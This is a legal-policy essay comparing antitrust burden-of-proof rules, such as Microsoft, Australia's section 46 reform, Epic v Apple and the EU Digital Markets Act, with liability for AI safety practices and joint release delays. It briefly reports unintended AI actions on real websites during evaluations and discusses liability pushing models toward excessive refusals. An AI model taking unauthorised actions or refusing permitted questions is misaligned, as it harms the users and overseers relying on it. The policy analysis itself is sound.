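| Forbade computer makers to remove the Internet Explorer icon | Its copyright in Windows, an argument the court thought close to frivolous | Unlawful |
| Left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs | None | Unlawful |
| Sometimes overrode the user's choice of another browser | Technical reasons, which the government did not rebut or outweigh | Lawful |
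| Forbade computer makers to replace the Windows desktop automatically at start-up | Preventing a drastic alteration of its copyrighted work | Lawful, because this outweighed a marginal harm |

Under this procedure, the court settled most of these disputes without weighing harm against benefit. Microsoft lost over the removal tool because it gave no reason for the change, and the government lost over the browser override because it did not rebut Microsoft's reasons. Requiring the company to explain itself makes sense because, as Baker notes, defendants hold most of the information about the benefits they claim. But the company's duty is closer to a burden of production than to a burden of persuasion. The plaintiff still has to convince the court that the conduct did harm and, if the plaintiff cannot rebut the justification, that the harm outweighed the benefit.

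The judges also wrote that holding a monopolist liable for redesigning its product will inevitably deter some innovation, especially in a market that changes quickly. This concern made them sceptical of the government's claims about product design, but they did not give Microsoft immunity.

The steps have weaknesses. A company with no good reason for its conduct will still win if the plaintiff cannot prove the effect on competition. The same evidence can also point to both a harm and a benefit. Computer makers avoided installing a second browser partly because two icons would confuse beginners, who would then make expensive calls to the helpline. The court treated this as proof that the compulsory icon kept Navigator out, but it is also a reason some users might be better off with a single browser. A judge who reaches the fourth step has to do much the same weighing as Williamson proposed,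 with no better figures.

Some conservatives would prefer broad safe harbours, arguing that vague rules leave companies unsure what is legal and make them too cautious. Baker replies that a flat ban would be just as clear. Where the rules give too little guidance, he would add structure to the court's inquiry rather than exempt the conduct.

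## What happened when competition law changed the test or the burden

In 2017 Australia extended its law on the misuse of market power to cover conduct with harmful effects, whatever the company's purpose. Opponents predicted that dominant companies would be afraid to cut prices and improve products, much as Easterbrook's argument implies. An earlier draft would also have made companies prove their own defence, so the debate covered both changes at issue for AI developers.

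### Section 46 before the reform

Section 46 of Australia's competition statute applies to companies with substantial market power, even if they are not monopolies. Under the old version, such a company broke the law only if it took advantage of its power for the purpose of eliminating or seriously damaging a competitor, keeping a newcomer out of a market, or deterring someone from competing.

*The Big Chill* (Kemp, 2017) compared the laws on such conduct in several countries and argued that both parts of the Australian test allowed harmful conduct. Some courts excused a company if a business without market power could have done the same thing. For example, a small shop that signs an exclusive deal with a supplier does little harm, because its rivals can buy elsewhere. A dominant supermarket that signs the same deal with the only large supplier may leave its rivals with nothing to sell, but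 it could argue in its defence that a small shop could have signed the deal too.

Courts also required proof of what the company actually intended. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), said in 2002 that it had not brought a section 46 case for about six years, and that it had sometimes decided against bringing one because it could not prove purpose. The purpose test was also too broad in one respect, since most competitive businesses would be glad to damage a competitor.

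Official reviews considered an effects test more than a dozen times from the 1970s onwards, but only one recommended it before 2014. The others postponed the question or decided that the change would create too much uncertainty for business. The 2003 review said that later reviews should not revisit the question.

### A defence the company would have had to prove

In September 2014 a government-appointed panel led by Ian Harper published a draft that replaced the old test. It would have banned conduct by a powerful company that had the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. The panel recognised that this could catch useful conduct, so it added a defence. According to O’Malley and Chora (2015), in *Harper Review recommendations on s.46*, a company would have escaped liability by proving two things:

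- A company without substantial market power could rationally have made the same decision.
- The conduct was likely to advance the long-term interests of consumers.

The panel dropped this defence from its final report in March 2015 because few of those it consulted supported it. Critics objected that the first part kept the existing problems with "taking advantage" and moved the burden of proving it to the company. They thought the second part was too vague for a company to apply before it acted. They also considered the defence unnecessary, noting that other sections of the statute used the same effects test without one.

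Instead, the panel proposed a statutory instruction for courts to consider gains in efficiency, innovation, quality and price alongside any obstacles to rivals. Companies could also ask the ACCC to authorise conduct in advance. The government later removed the instruction to courts from its bill, on a Senate committee's advice, to keep the law simpler.

| Version of section 46 | What the plaintiff or regulator must prove, besides market power | What the company must prove |
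|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | That the company took advantage of its power for a forbidden purpose | Nothing |
| 2014 draft | The purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition | The two-part defence |
| Enacted in 2017 | The purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition | Nothing |

The change in the last row relieved companies of a burden of proof, but it also took away a defence. Under the draft, a company that had weakened competition could still have won by proving that consumers would benefit in the long run. Kemp points out that the new test has no such exception. A court can count benefits only as far as they increase rivalry in the same market, and it cannot excuse a substantial loss of competition because consumers gained overall. A company can therefore be better off with a broad defence that it must prove than with no burden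 and no defence.

### The predictions and Kemp's findings

The federal opposition called the reform a "multi-billion dollar disaster waiting to happen". Graeme Samuel and Stephen King, two prominent critics, argued that it would stop an efficient business from beating its rivals with better products at lower prices. The supermarket chain Woolworths also warned that it would have a chilling effect.

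Kemp concluded that critics had often overstated these dangers. Australian courts had applied the same effects test under other sections for decades, comparing the likely future of competition with and without the disputed conduct. A company that cuts its prices or improves its product adds to competition, even if weaker rivals go out of business. The courts had instead condemned conduct such as that of Rural Press, a newspaper publisher that threatened a small newcomer, River News, which then left the market. Its exit deprived readers of a wider choice of news and advertisers of lower rates.

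The burden of persuasion also stays with the plaintiff. Australia has neither the juries nor the triple damages that make American lawyers especially worried about vague antitrust rules.

But Kemp found subtler weaknesses. The new test does not require that the conduct shut anybody out. For example, a manufacturer might stop selling an ingredient to other companies because it needs the whole supply for its own promising new product. Competition in the ingredient would fall, although the manufacturer had done nothing to suppress a rival.

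The word "substantially" is also vague. In 1987 a court found that refusing to supply Salomon ski boots to one discount shop was likely to lessen competition substantially. The court gave no sign of considering whether other brands, which had two-thirds of the market, would keep prices down.

Kemp's criticism most relevant to safety conduct concerns well-meant changes that turn out badly. A dominant company might redesign a product because it sincerely expects consumers to benefit. If they don't benefit and the new design drives out rivals, the company could be liable for the effect, and the court may not consider whether its ruling will discourage other companies from innovating. Similarly, nobody can be sure beforehand that a safety practice will be beneficial. A company can reduce the risk of liability by seeking authorisation, but it may not want to put its research plans through a slow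 official process.

Kemp also worried that "likely" sets too low a bar, because Australian courts take it to mean only a real chance. Jagot (2021), then a Federal Court judge, gives good reason to discount this worry. *Some Thoughts about Proof in Competition Cases* describes three recent cases in which the ACCC had to prove a likely effect on competition. The ACCC lost all three for lack of proof, although one was still under appeal when Jagot wrote.

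In one of these cases, the ACCC opposed a merger between Vodafone and TPG, arguing that TPG would otherwise build its own mobile network. TPG had begun to build one in 2017, but by the 2019 hearing, government security guidance on Huawei equipment, along with technical and financial difficulties, had ended the plan. In another, the appeal judges held that failing to rule out a new competitor did not prove a real chance that one would appear. A regulator that had to prove what attackers were likely to do with a new AI model would also have to predict other people's decisions and could easily fail in the same way.

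### The years without a contested judgment

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much useful conduct the 2017 reform discouraged. *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, a legal guide from Chambers and Partners, counts 18 cases under the new section 46, 16 of them involving private litigants. That is a large increase, because private suits were rare under the old test. But the count leaves out companies that cancelled a price cut for fear of being sued. It also doesn't show how many of the suits were justified, since several were settled or withdrawn.

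If uncertainty discourages useful conduct, the effect should have been strongest in these years, because companies had no judgment in a contested case to guide them until August 2025. A researcher could compare how prices changed after the reform at dominant Australian companies and at similar companies in New Zealand, which kept its purpose test for several more years. That comparison would still miss products that companies never launched. No disaster of the kind predicted is obvious, which counts against the most extreme forecasts, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

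### Epic Games v Apple and Epic Games v Google

The first contested judgments under the new test concerned security, so they are especially useful for drafting a rule on AI safety. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to its video game *Fortnite* to avoid Apple's and Google's commissions of about 30%, and both companies removed the game from their app stores. Epic sued them in Australia. Justice Jonathan Beach heard the cases over four months in 2024, together with two class actions on behalf of app developers and users.

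Apple allowed iPhone users to install apps only from its own App Store, and required developers to use its payment system for digital purchases. It argued that other stores and payment systems would let in fraud and malware. Google allowed apps from elsewhere, but Epic complained that Google's contracts and technical restrictions made this impractical.

Beach ruled that both companies had misused their market power. Sinha, Wilts and colleagues (2025) report in *Epic Games' Australian victory casts doubt on Apple's global defense model* that he accepted security as one of the App Store's premium features but also found that Apple had a substantial anticompetitive purpose. Under Australian law, that purpose does not have to be the only one.

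There was also evidence that Apple could protect its users in less restrictive ways. European regulation had already forced it to open up, and it had maintained security there. Gilbert + Tobin (2025), an Australian law firm, notes that Apple allowed other payment methods for physical goods bought through apps, without security problems. According to Beach's written reasons, as summarised in MLex's *Judgment released in Epic Games' Australian antitrust case against Apple* (2025), much of the iPhone's security can also work regardless of where an app comes from. Lawyers Weekly reported that Beach considered the restrictions disproportionate. The danger was real, but it did not justify shutting out rivals more than safety required.

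Epic had the burden of proving its case, but Beach also wrote that Apple had failed to persuade him that opening up would seriously harm security, privacy and users' experience. Apple lost this point for lack of convincing evidence even though the Harper panel had dropped its formal burden shift before the reform reached Parliament. A company that relies on a safety justification should expect to need convincing evidence for it in any court, since the company usually knows most about the danger.

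Google did better on one point, as Beach ruled that it had not imposed or kept its technical restrictions in order to lessen competition. He also rejected Epic's claims that the two companies had engaged in exclusive dealing, made anticompetitive agreements and acted unconscionably. So the court distinguished between restrictions, and a security argument could succeed.

The effects test probably mattered most for payment systems, where Beach found only an anticompetitive effect or likely effect. Those claims would probably have failed under the old section. On app distribution, he found both an anticompetitive purpose and effect, so a purpose test might have led to the same result.

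The American judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had largely accepted Apple's security argument in 2021 and held that it had not broken federal antitrust law. The different outcome in Australia is only weak evidence of what an effects test does, because US law requires proof of monopoly power, the two judges defined the markets differently, and in 2021 there was no European experience to consider.

### Remedies, appeals and doubts about the law

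In October 2026 Beach ordered Apple to let Australians install apps from rival stores and directly from developers. According to Engadget's *Fortnite is coming back to Apple's Australian App Store following court ruling*, the company must comply by 1 March 2027 or show by mid-February that it needs longer. The court did not set the company's fees and accepted that Apple may seek a commercial return on its intellectual property.

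Information Age's *Apple ordered to allow third-party app stores in Australia* reports that apps from outside the App Store must still pass an automated security and privacy scan. Apple or a suitably qualified third party must also notarise them (certify them as checked). Beach kept the safety check but removed Apple's exclusive control over who could pass it. That distinction may also matter for AI companies' joint safety measures. Apple said it would appeal and ask for a stay, which would suspend the orders.

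Google will face no such orders, because it reached a global settlement with Epic. The court dismissed Epic's case against Google by consent in March 2026, according to the ACCC (2026). Both companies still face the class actions. In *Anthony v Apple Inc*, Beach (2025) found that they had probably charged developers materially more than they would have in a competitive market, but he could not yet say how much more. The plaintiffs' experts estimated that a competitive commission would be 10% to 20%, and calculated that Apple's average rate in Australia was between 26.6% and 29.1%.

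The case took almost six years from Epic's first filing to the orders against Apple. In October 2025 the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said the ruling showed that existing law could work, but that its slowness and limits strengthened the case for rules set in advance (Panichi and Sinha, 2025, *Epic Games ruling confirms need for 'ex ante' regulation*). Brent Fisse, a competition lawyer whose criticisms of the reform were partly adopted by Kemp, warned in LSJ that "victory laps would be premature".

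In 2016, opponents feared that the new test would deter too much, whereas Cass-Gottlieb thinks it does too little to restrain the largest technology companies. Both could be right, because a slow and uncertain law may deter cautious companies while letting the most determined ones carry on for years.

### South Africa's two categories

South Africa's Competition Act, as it stood when Kemp wrote in 2017, made companies liable only for actual effects, regardless of their purpose. A complainant had to prove that a dominant company had made it harder for another firm to enter or expand in a market, and that this had harmed competition. The next step depended on whether the conduct was on a list of five acts:

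- exclusive dealing, or persuading others not to deal with a competitor
- refusing to supply scarce goods to a competitor
- tying or bundling products
- selling below cost
- buying up scarce resources

| | Listed acts | All other exclusionary conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove whether the benefits outweighed the harm | The company | The complainant |
| Fine for a first offence | Yes, possibly a large one | None |

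This design gave companies clear warning about the conduct most likely to do harm, and it was lenient towards anything new. A redesigned product, for instance, would not be on the list, so the company would pay no fine the first time, even if the redesign had harmed competition in a way nobody could have foreseen.

In Kaplow's terms, the expected fine for a first unlisted offence is zero, however weak the evidence a court accepts. The rule will therefore discourage very little conduct, whether useful or harmful. Kemp reports that South African commentators saw this weakness in deterrence, although companies still had to consider damages claims and their reputations. Simon Roberts, an economist who reviewed the country's record, thought the separate rules for particular acts had made the law harder to enforce.

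A similar list for AI developers would leave out the newest shortcuts, which may be the most dangerous. But a legislature could keep the burden on the complainant for unlisted conduct and still allow a fine for a first offence, perhaps a smaller one.

### Putting the burden on large platforms

European policy has moved towards making the largest digital platforms justify their conduct. In a passage that Jagot quotes, the 2019 Crémer report, written by experts for the European Commission, suggested forbidding potentially harmful conduct by a dominant company unless the company proves that the conduct helps competition. The suggestion applied to highly concentrated markets that newcomers struggle to enter and where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it.

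This reverses Easterbrook's conclusion by dropping his premise that new competitors will correct a wrongful acquittal. If they cannot enter the market, a legislature has more reason to accept some wrongful convictions.

Aurelien Portuese, a critic of what he calls precautionary antitrust, argued that this approach would harm innovation. He also thought that reversing the burden of proof would abandon a basic principle of the rule of law. Jagot took no side on the policy but answered the legal objection. She noted that legislatures often shift the burden in statutes meant to prevent harm, and gave several Australian examples:

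- An employer accused of punishing a worker for a forbidden reason must prove that it acted for some other reason.
- An organisation whose rules put disabled people at a disadvantage must prove that the rules are reasonable.
- A business that makes a prediction to consumers must produce evidence that it had reasonable grounds, or the law treats the prediction as misleading.

The duty in the last example is close to a burden of production and is probably the nearest model for a developer's published claims about its safety testing. The business has to show what it knew when it made the claim, which a careful business can do easily by keeping its records.

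The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further than the Crémer report by imposing fixed duties on the platforms it designates as gatekeepers. Gilbert + Tobin explain that gatekeepers such as Apple and Google must allow other app stores and payment systems, so nobody has to prove in each case that a closed store harms competition. A gatekeeper may still protect its devices from dangerous apps, but it must justify its measures as strictly necessary and proportionate. Beach reached a similar position after years of litigation, ordering Apple to open up but letting it keep the security scan.

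Australia may adopt its own advance rules. The Treasury's *A new digital competition regime* (2024) proposed rules for large platforms, including a test for excusing conduct with countervailing benefits. The Law Council of Australia objected to making that test stricter than the existing test of whether the public benefits on balance. Apple warned the government in February 2025 that copying Europe would expose Australians to scams and security problems. The government has since committed to a new regime, and the ACCC was still working on it with the Treasury in 2026.

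## Which parts of the argument apply to safety conduct

The Crémer report dropped one of Easterbrook's premises. People who warn that AI liability will have a chilling effect rely on similar premises, and a drafter should check each against what frontier developers do. Even US competition law applies the argument selectively. According to a passage that Wright reproduces, the Supreme Court had singled out two practices, predatory pricing and predatory buying, as needing a specially designed test because of its concern about false positives. In predatory buying, a company overpays for supplies to deprive its rivals of them.

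### Whether anything corrects a wrongful acquittal

Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Error Costs*, summarizes Easterbrook's reasoning as a comparison of how long mistakes last. In safety, unlike in antitrust, wrongly clearing a defendant can be the longer-lasting mistake. If a court wrongly clears the developer that skipped its test, other developers learn that they can skip theirs. New companies entering the market won't restore the hospitals' ruined equipment or, if a later model helps someone make a pathogen, bring back the people it kills. New entrants may make matters worse, because one way to win customers is to release a model before more careful rivals have finished testing.

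The difference is smaller for everyday failures. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can often correct a fault quickly, and users who get bad answers can switch to a competitor. Wrongful findings of liability can also do permanent harm. If fear of lawsuits keeps a good diagnostic model off the market for a year, some patients may die of illnesses it would have caught.

Still, bad legal rules do not always last. Congress replaced the rule in *Stratton Oakmont* within nine months, and New York repealed its ban on unreasonably risky deployments a few months after enacting it. Because bad rules can be corrected, a legislature has good reason to accept weaker proof against a developer whose shortcut could kill thousands of people. It has much less reason to do so when a software update would fix the problem. Weaker proof is also most useful to a regulator that can act before the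 harm, since a verdict after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it and the developer may be unable to pay.

### Who gains from a safety practice

A company that cuts its prices wins customers. Kemp notes that competition law generally lets a company keep a monopoly it has earned with better or cheaper products, partly because the hope of monopoly profits encourages companies to improve their products. A company with a good product can therefore weigh a large expected reward against a small risk of a lawsuit.

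Much safety work brings developers no reward comparable to the profit from a price cut. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) observes that users harmed by an AI system can take their business elsewhere or demand compensation, but outsiders have no such leverage. The hospitals, for example, never bought anything from the developer whose model helped ruin their equipment. If a test that would protect them is worth only $100,000 to the developer, and running it adds more than that to the developer's expected damages, the developer will drop the test. A price cut that brought in $50 million in extra profit would still be well worth making if it added the same amount to expected damages.

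If a safety practice is worth so little to a developer that legal risk would deter it, the developer may never adopt it anyway. Many practices benefit developers because they reduce liability. A developer that tests its model and fixes the problems it finds is less likely to have to pay for damage caused by a computer worm. Relieving developers of liability to protect such practices could remove the main reason for them. Some safety work also attracts customers, as a price cut does, and can therefore withstand some legal risk. For example, businesses will pay for a model that keeps their data private.

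The worked example of Kaplow's model suggested that shifting the burden of proof could encourage developers to test but still discourage them from warning rivals about a newly discovered weakness. Such a warning does little for the developer's defence against the hospitals and might help the hospitals' lawyers, so a drafter who wants developers to share warnings will have to protect those warnings separately.

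### Why a test report is not like a price cut

In a predatory pricing case, the low price is the alleged offence. The hospitals would sue the developer for releasing a dangerous model, not for testing it, and would use the test report to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Fear of creating evidence can still strongly affect what companies put in writing, as it did for the companies whose lawyers asked for no written report after a cyberattack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, argues that there is no reason to expect the AI industry to be an exception.

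Public admissions can attract lawsuits too. DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial from October 2026, called for lawsuits over hacking incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed, and suggested that legislatures could hold the companies to a higher standard. A cautious lawyer might take this as a warning against volunteering bad news, although the editorial objected to the hacking.

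A safety test report is evidence about a developer's decision to release a model, so a statute can protect testing without excusing the release. Competition law cannot do the same in a pricing case, because the price cut is itself the alleged violation and protecting it means acquitting the company. An AI statute could limit how plaintiffs use test reports, or it could require developers to produce evidence of their care. Under the second rule, having no test records would hurt a developer's defense, as a bad report can.

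Easterbrook's argument applies much more directly in the few cases where the safety practice itself may be the alleged wrong. Outside researchers who probe a model for weaknesses can face legal claims for doing so, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. A test can also cause harm directly. Some of the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in 2026 happened during evaluations.

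### What developers know and courts do not

Ramakrishnan describes a very large gap in technical knowledge between frontier developers and almost everyone else, including regulators, judges and academics. Plaintiffs who obtain every relevant document may still struggle to find an expert who can explain the material to a jury. Former employees of the developers founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also depend on the developers for access to models, which gives their staff a reason not to testify against the developers.

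This imbalance is milder in competition cases, because anyone can see a price and outside economists can study the market. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether a test of a frontier model was demanding enough.

The gap is easy to overstate, however. Ramakrishnan points out that courts do not need to understand how a model works internally to decide whether its developer was careful. In cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car's death rate. Developers also have no special knowledge of dangers that nobody yet understands. If a developer had to prove that it had ruled out every unknown danger, it would lose no matter how careful it had been.

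The knowledge gap is a good reason to make the developer show what it did and what it knew, which it can do more easily than anyone else. It is a weaker reason to make the developer lose when that evidence leaves the question evenly balanced. In Deffains and Fluet's (2012) economic model, plaintiffs should have to prove negligence when injured people rarely sue, and defendants should have to prove care when suits are frequent. Frontier developers now face many suits over chatbot conversations but few, if any, like the hospitals', so the same rule may not suit both kinds of case.

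### Courts without a settled standard of care

Easterbrook's worry about judges' mistakes applies well to frontier AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball notes that lawyers have struggled to develop negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. A developer choosing between two and six weeks of testing has no established standard to consult.

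In competition law, fear of a mistaken verdict leads to higher prices. In safety, it may lead to more care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a company that must decide how much risk to take without knowing how much a court will tolerate. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, the company's net gain from taking slightly more risk is:

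[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

L is the expected harm to other people, and F is the chance that a court finds the company liable. L′ and F′ are how fast each grows as the company takes more risk. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm the company can expect not to pay for. The part after it is the cost of being more likely to lose in court, since a company that loses pays for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the result is positive and is too cautious if it is negative.

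Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm from a model is $10 million with full testing and $12 million without the last week, so that week is worth $2 million to society. With full testing, the developer has a 40% chance of being held liable, so it expects to pay $4 million.

| If the developer cuts the week, its chance of liability | Expected damages after the cut | Most the developer would pay to keep the week |
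|---|---|---|
| Rises to 60% | $7.2 million | $3.2 million, which is too much |
| Rises to 45% | $5.4 million | $1.4 million, which is too little |
| Falls to 30%, because there is no damaging report | $3.6 million | Nothing, because cutting the week saves $0.4 million in damages |

An uncertain standard therefore produces too much testing when courts respond strongly to a developer's care, and too little when their verdicts are close to random. Baker similarly argues that more false positives can weaken deterrence, because a company that expects courts to hold it liable anyway gains too little from being careful. The last row shows the chilling of safety work, which Calfee and Craswell's model leaves out because they assume that more care always reduces the chance of liability.

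Courts will also find some questions much easier than others. *Antitrust Error* (Devlin and Jacobs, 2010) criticises US competition law for assuming that the risk of mistake is uniform, and the same assumption would be wrong for AI. A judge can usually tell whether a developer falsified a result or skipped a test it had promised to run, but will find it far harder to tell whether a partial fix was good enough. If developers bore the burden of proof, few careful ones would be held liable on the easier questions, but many could be held liable over whether a partial fix was adequate.

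### When caution has victims

The competition argument fits the release of useful models better than safety work. Releasing a model, like cutting a price, benefits other people directly, and it is the act plaintiffs challenge. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner can break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He finds it implausible that the developer should have to pay merely because its release made the theft possible.

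Liability can also affect how a model answers individual questions. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who had to pay whenever someone used the information for self-harm might make the model refuse far too often.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose the model answers a million such questions, each from a different user. Each answer is worth $5 to the user and earns the developer one cent, but one user misuses the information and causes $1 million of harm. The answers do $4 million more good than harm, but the developer earns only $10,000 from them. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the $1 million, so it would have the model refuse to answer. Under negligence, a court should find the answers reasonable, but if the chance of a wrong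 ruling against the developer is more than 1%, its expected liability exceeds its earnings.

People harmed by refusals, such as someone who takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot would not discuss the medicine, are also unlikely to sue. Competition between developers offers some protection, since users may abandon a model that refuses too much. Losing them could easily cost the developer more than a cent per question, so the figures probably overstate its reluctance to answer.

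Security is a similar case. Ramakrishnan expects strong hacking abilities to spread to many models. After that, publishing another such model's weights might help defenders more than attackers, though he calls the balance an open question. The hospitals' security staff might have used the model to find the weakness before the worm exploited it.

Weil thinks the fear that liability will chill innovation is overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will have strong incentives to invest even after paying for the harm it causes, just as society can make factories pay for their pollution and still have steel. This argument is persuasive about whether companies will build AI at all, but much less so about whether they will let it give an answer that earns them a cent while users get nearly all the benefit.

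Weil has suggested subsidies for AI development that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer with a generous general subsidy would still have a reason to make its model refuse risky questions. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would change that, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create one.

Judges can limit negligence liability by ruling early in a case that the defendant owed no duty of care. For example, courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer for every harm that follows a useful answer from its model would make such rulings less effective, so a drafter should tie the shift to specific failures of care.

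### Chilled safety work and chilled development

The claims that liability discourages safety work and that it discourages development need different evidence. To support the claim about development, Ball lists technologies that benefited from limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. The list does not show that the limits caused the innovation, and vaccine makers still had to test their products. Even if the limits did cause it, that would not show that lawsuits stop companies from testing.

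Ball also thinks that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If so, the same costs should do little to discourage development. Evidence that companies suppress investigators' findings supports protecting those findings, but it is not a reason to excuse a careless release.

Liability can slow development while increasing safety work. This happens if fear of a lawsuit persuades the developer to run the hacking test and postpone its release by a month. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the test found and how much good the model would have done in that month. Liability can also reduce safety work without slowing development, if the developer skips the test to avoid creating evidence and releases on time. An opponent of liability may fairly raise both dangers, but should not count the month's delay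 as proof that liability makes developers less careful.

How much negligence law affects development depends partly on whether courts will question the decision to release a model. Weil expects them to ask only narrow questions, such as whether the developer used well-established safety practices. He notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treat AI models the same way, negligence law could discourage some releases as well as some safety work, though these would include the releases that most need stopping.

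| Premise | Competition | Safety | Effect on the proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful acquittals correct themselves | Sometimes, if new competitors can enter | Not after a catastrophe, but often for faults a developer can fix | Accept weaker proof of shortcuts that risk a catastrophe |
| Useful conduct brings its own reward | Lower prices win customers | Protecting outsiders earns little beyond lower liability | Let proof of care reduce liability, and protect warnings to others separately |
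| The useful act is also the alleged offence | Yes, for price cuts | Rarely for tests and reports, but often for releases and answers | Make missing safety records costly, without presuming fault from every harmful release |
| The defendant knows most | Yes, but outsiders can study the market | Yes, and the gap is wider, except for dangers nobody understands | Make the developer produce evidence; the case for making it persuade the court is weaker |
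| Courts often make mistakes | Yes, about new business practices | Yes, about partial fixes, but less so about falsified or missing tests | Shift the burden on questions courts can answer reliably |

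## Safety measures that also restrain competition

Suppose the security staff run their test and conclude that the new model, and probably two rivals' models, would help novices attack hospital networks. The developer could delay its release for three months while hospitals repaired their systems. That would do little good if the rivals released on schedule, and the developer would lose customers to them. Its chief executive therefore proposes that all three companies wait. A joint delay may be the most useful precaution available, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market.

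### How US courts sort agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, would apply to the plan. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects, including price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and bare limits on output. Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The usual order of proof under that rule, which the Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), resembles the steps in *Microsoft*.

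| | Agreements that courts condemn outright | Agreements that courts weigh |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove first | The rivals made an agreement of a forbidden kind | The rivals made an agreement, and it substantially harmed competition |
| What the companies can answer | They made no such agreement; a good motive is no defence | The agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible |
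| What the plaintiff must then prove | Nothing more about effects | A less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit, or the harm outweighs it |

Under either method, private plaintiffs must also prove that the agreement injured them. When the harm to competition is obvious, courts sometimes skip the detailed market study and make the companies justify the restriction at the outset.

How competitors pursue a safety goal often decides the case. Holland & Knight distinguishes agreeing to slow down from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The three developers could argue that waiting is a necessary part of a joint project to repair the hospitals' systems, since courts weigh restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. But the companies would need a real project, with engineers working on repairs, and the delay could last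 no longer than the repairs required.

### Public safety as a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to defending such a delay on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who won work by bidding low would cut corners, and that the resulting bridges and buildings would endanger the public.

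The Supreme Court ruled that the defence would fail whether or not this was true, and so did not examine the question. Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition improves the quality of goods as well as their price. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only an agreement's effect on competition. The Court added that so many products can hurt people if badly made that an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that believes competition does not suit it has to ask Congress for an exemption.

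The argument for slowing AI development together is uncomfortably similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. The danger it describes is much larger than a badly designed bridge, but the decision makes no exception for larger dangers.

The Supreme Court's decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States leaves room for some safety measures. The Court struck down the engineers' blanket ban on competitive bidding, which covered simple and complicated projects alike, but accepted that ethical rules which promote competition could be lawful. A shared test that lets a bank compare how easily attackers can hijack different models should be lawful, because it helps developers compete on security. A company can also present security as a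 feature its customers want, as Apple did in defending its App Store.

This approach works worst for the practices with the largest external benefits. The hospitals do not buy anything from the three developers, so protecting them from a worm doesn't improve any product in the market where the developers compete. Kaplow's model could include that benefit, but a court following *Professional Engineers* probably could not consider it. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that the majority had defined acceptable justifications too narrowly. A court facing a credible threat of mass deaths might act on that concern, but developers could not count on it.

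### Warnings, release conditions and restricted access

Companies can share warnings with much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said jointly that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers their statement a useful model for exchanges about weaknesses in AI models, misuse and incidents. The statement is less useful for discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of development, because companies compete on those. The developer in the running case could send its rivals the attack method and a fix, but its lawyers would have good reason to object if it also asked about the rivals' release dates.

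Shared release conditions are harder to classify. If the leading developers agreed that nobody would release a model until it passed a particular hacking test, the public might be safer, but the developers would also gain some control over each other's launches and those of smaller companies. In the newsletter *The “Safety” Cartel*, the commentator aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. The largest developers could afford a $50 million test, but the expense could keep a small developer out of the market.

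In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic tubing for wiring in its electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing abused the process by recruiting people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury applied the rule of reason and found the largest maker of steel tubing liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court also recognised that safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure prevents interested companies from biasing the result. AI developers would therefore face less antitrust risk if they let independent experts write the safety test.

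A developer is in a stronger legal position if it limits access to its own model without agreeing anything with a rival. A rival would generally have to prove monopolisation, starting with monopoly power, which is difficult while several frontier developers compete. The legal position of consortiums is less certain. According to aicentral, Anthropic gave members of its Project Glasswing consortium exclusive access to an early version of Mythos, which they use to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could breach section 1 of the Sherman Act. The case would be much stronger if members had helped to keep their own competitors out than if Anthropic had chosen them for their ability to repair vulnerable software.

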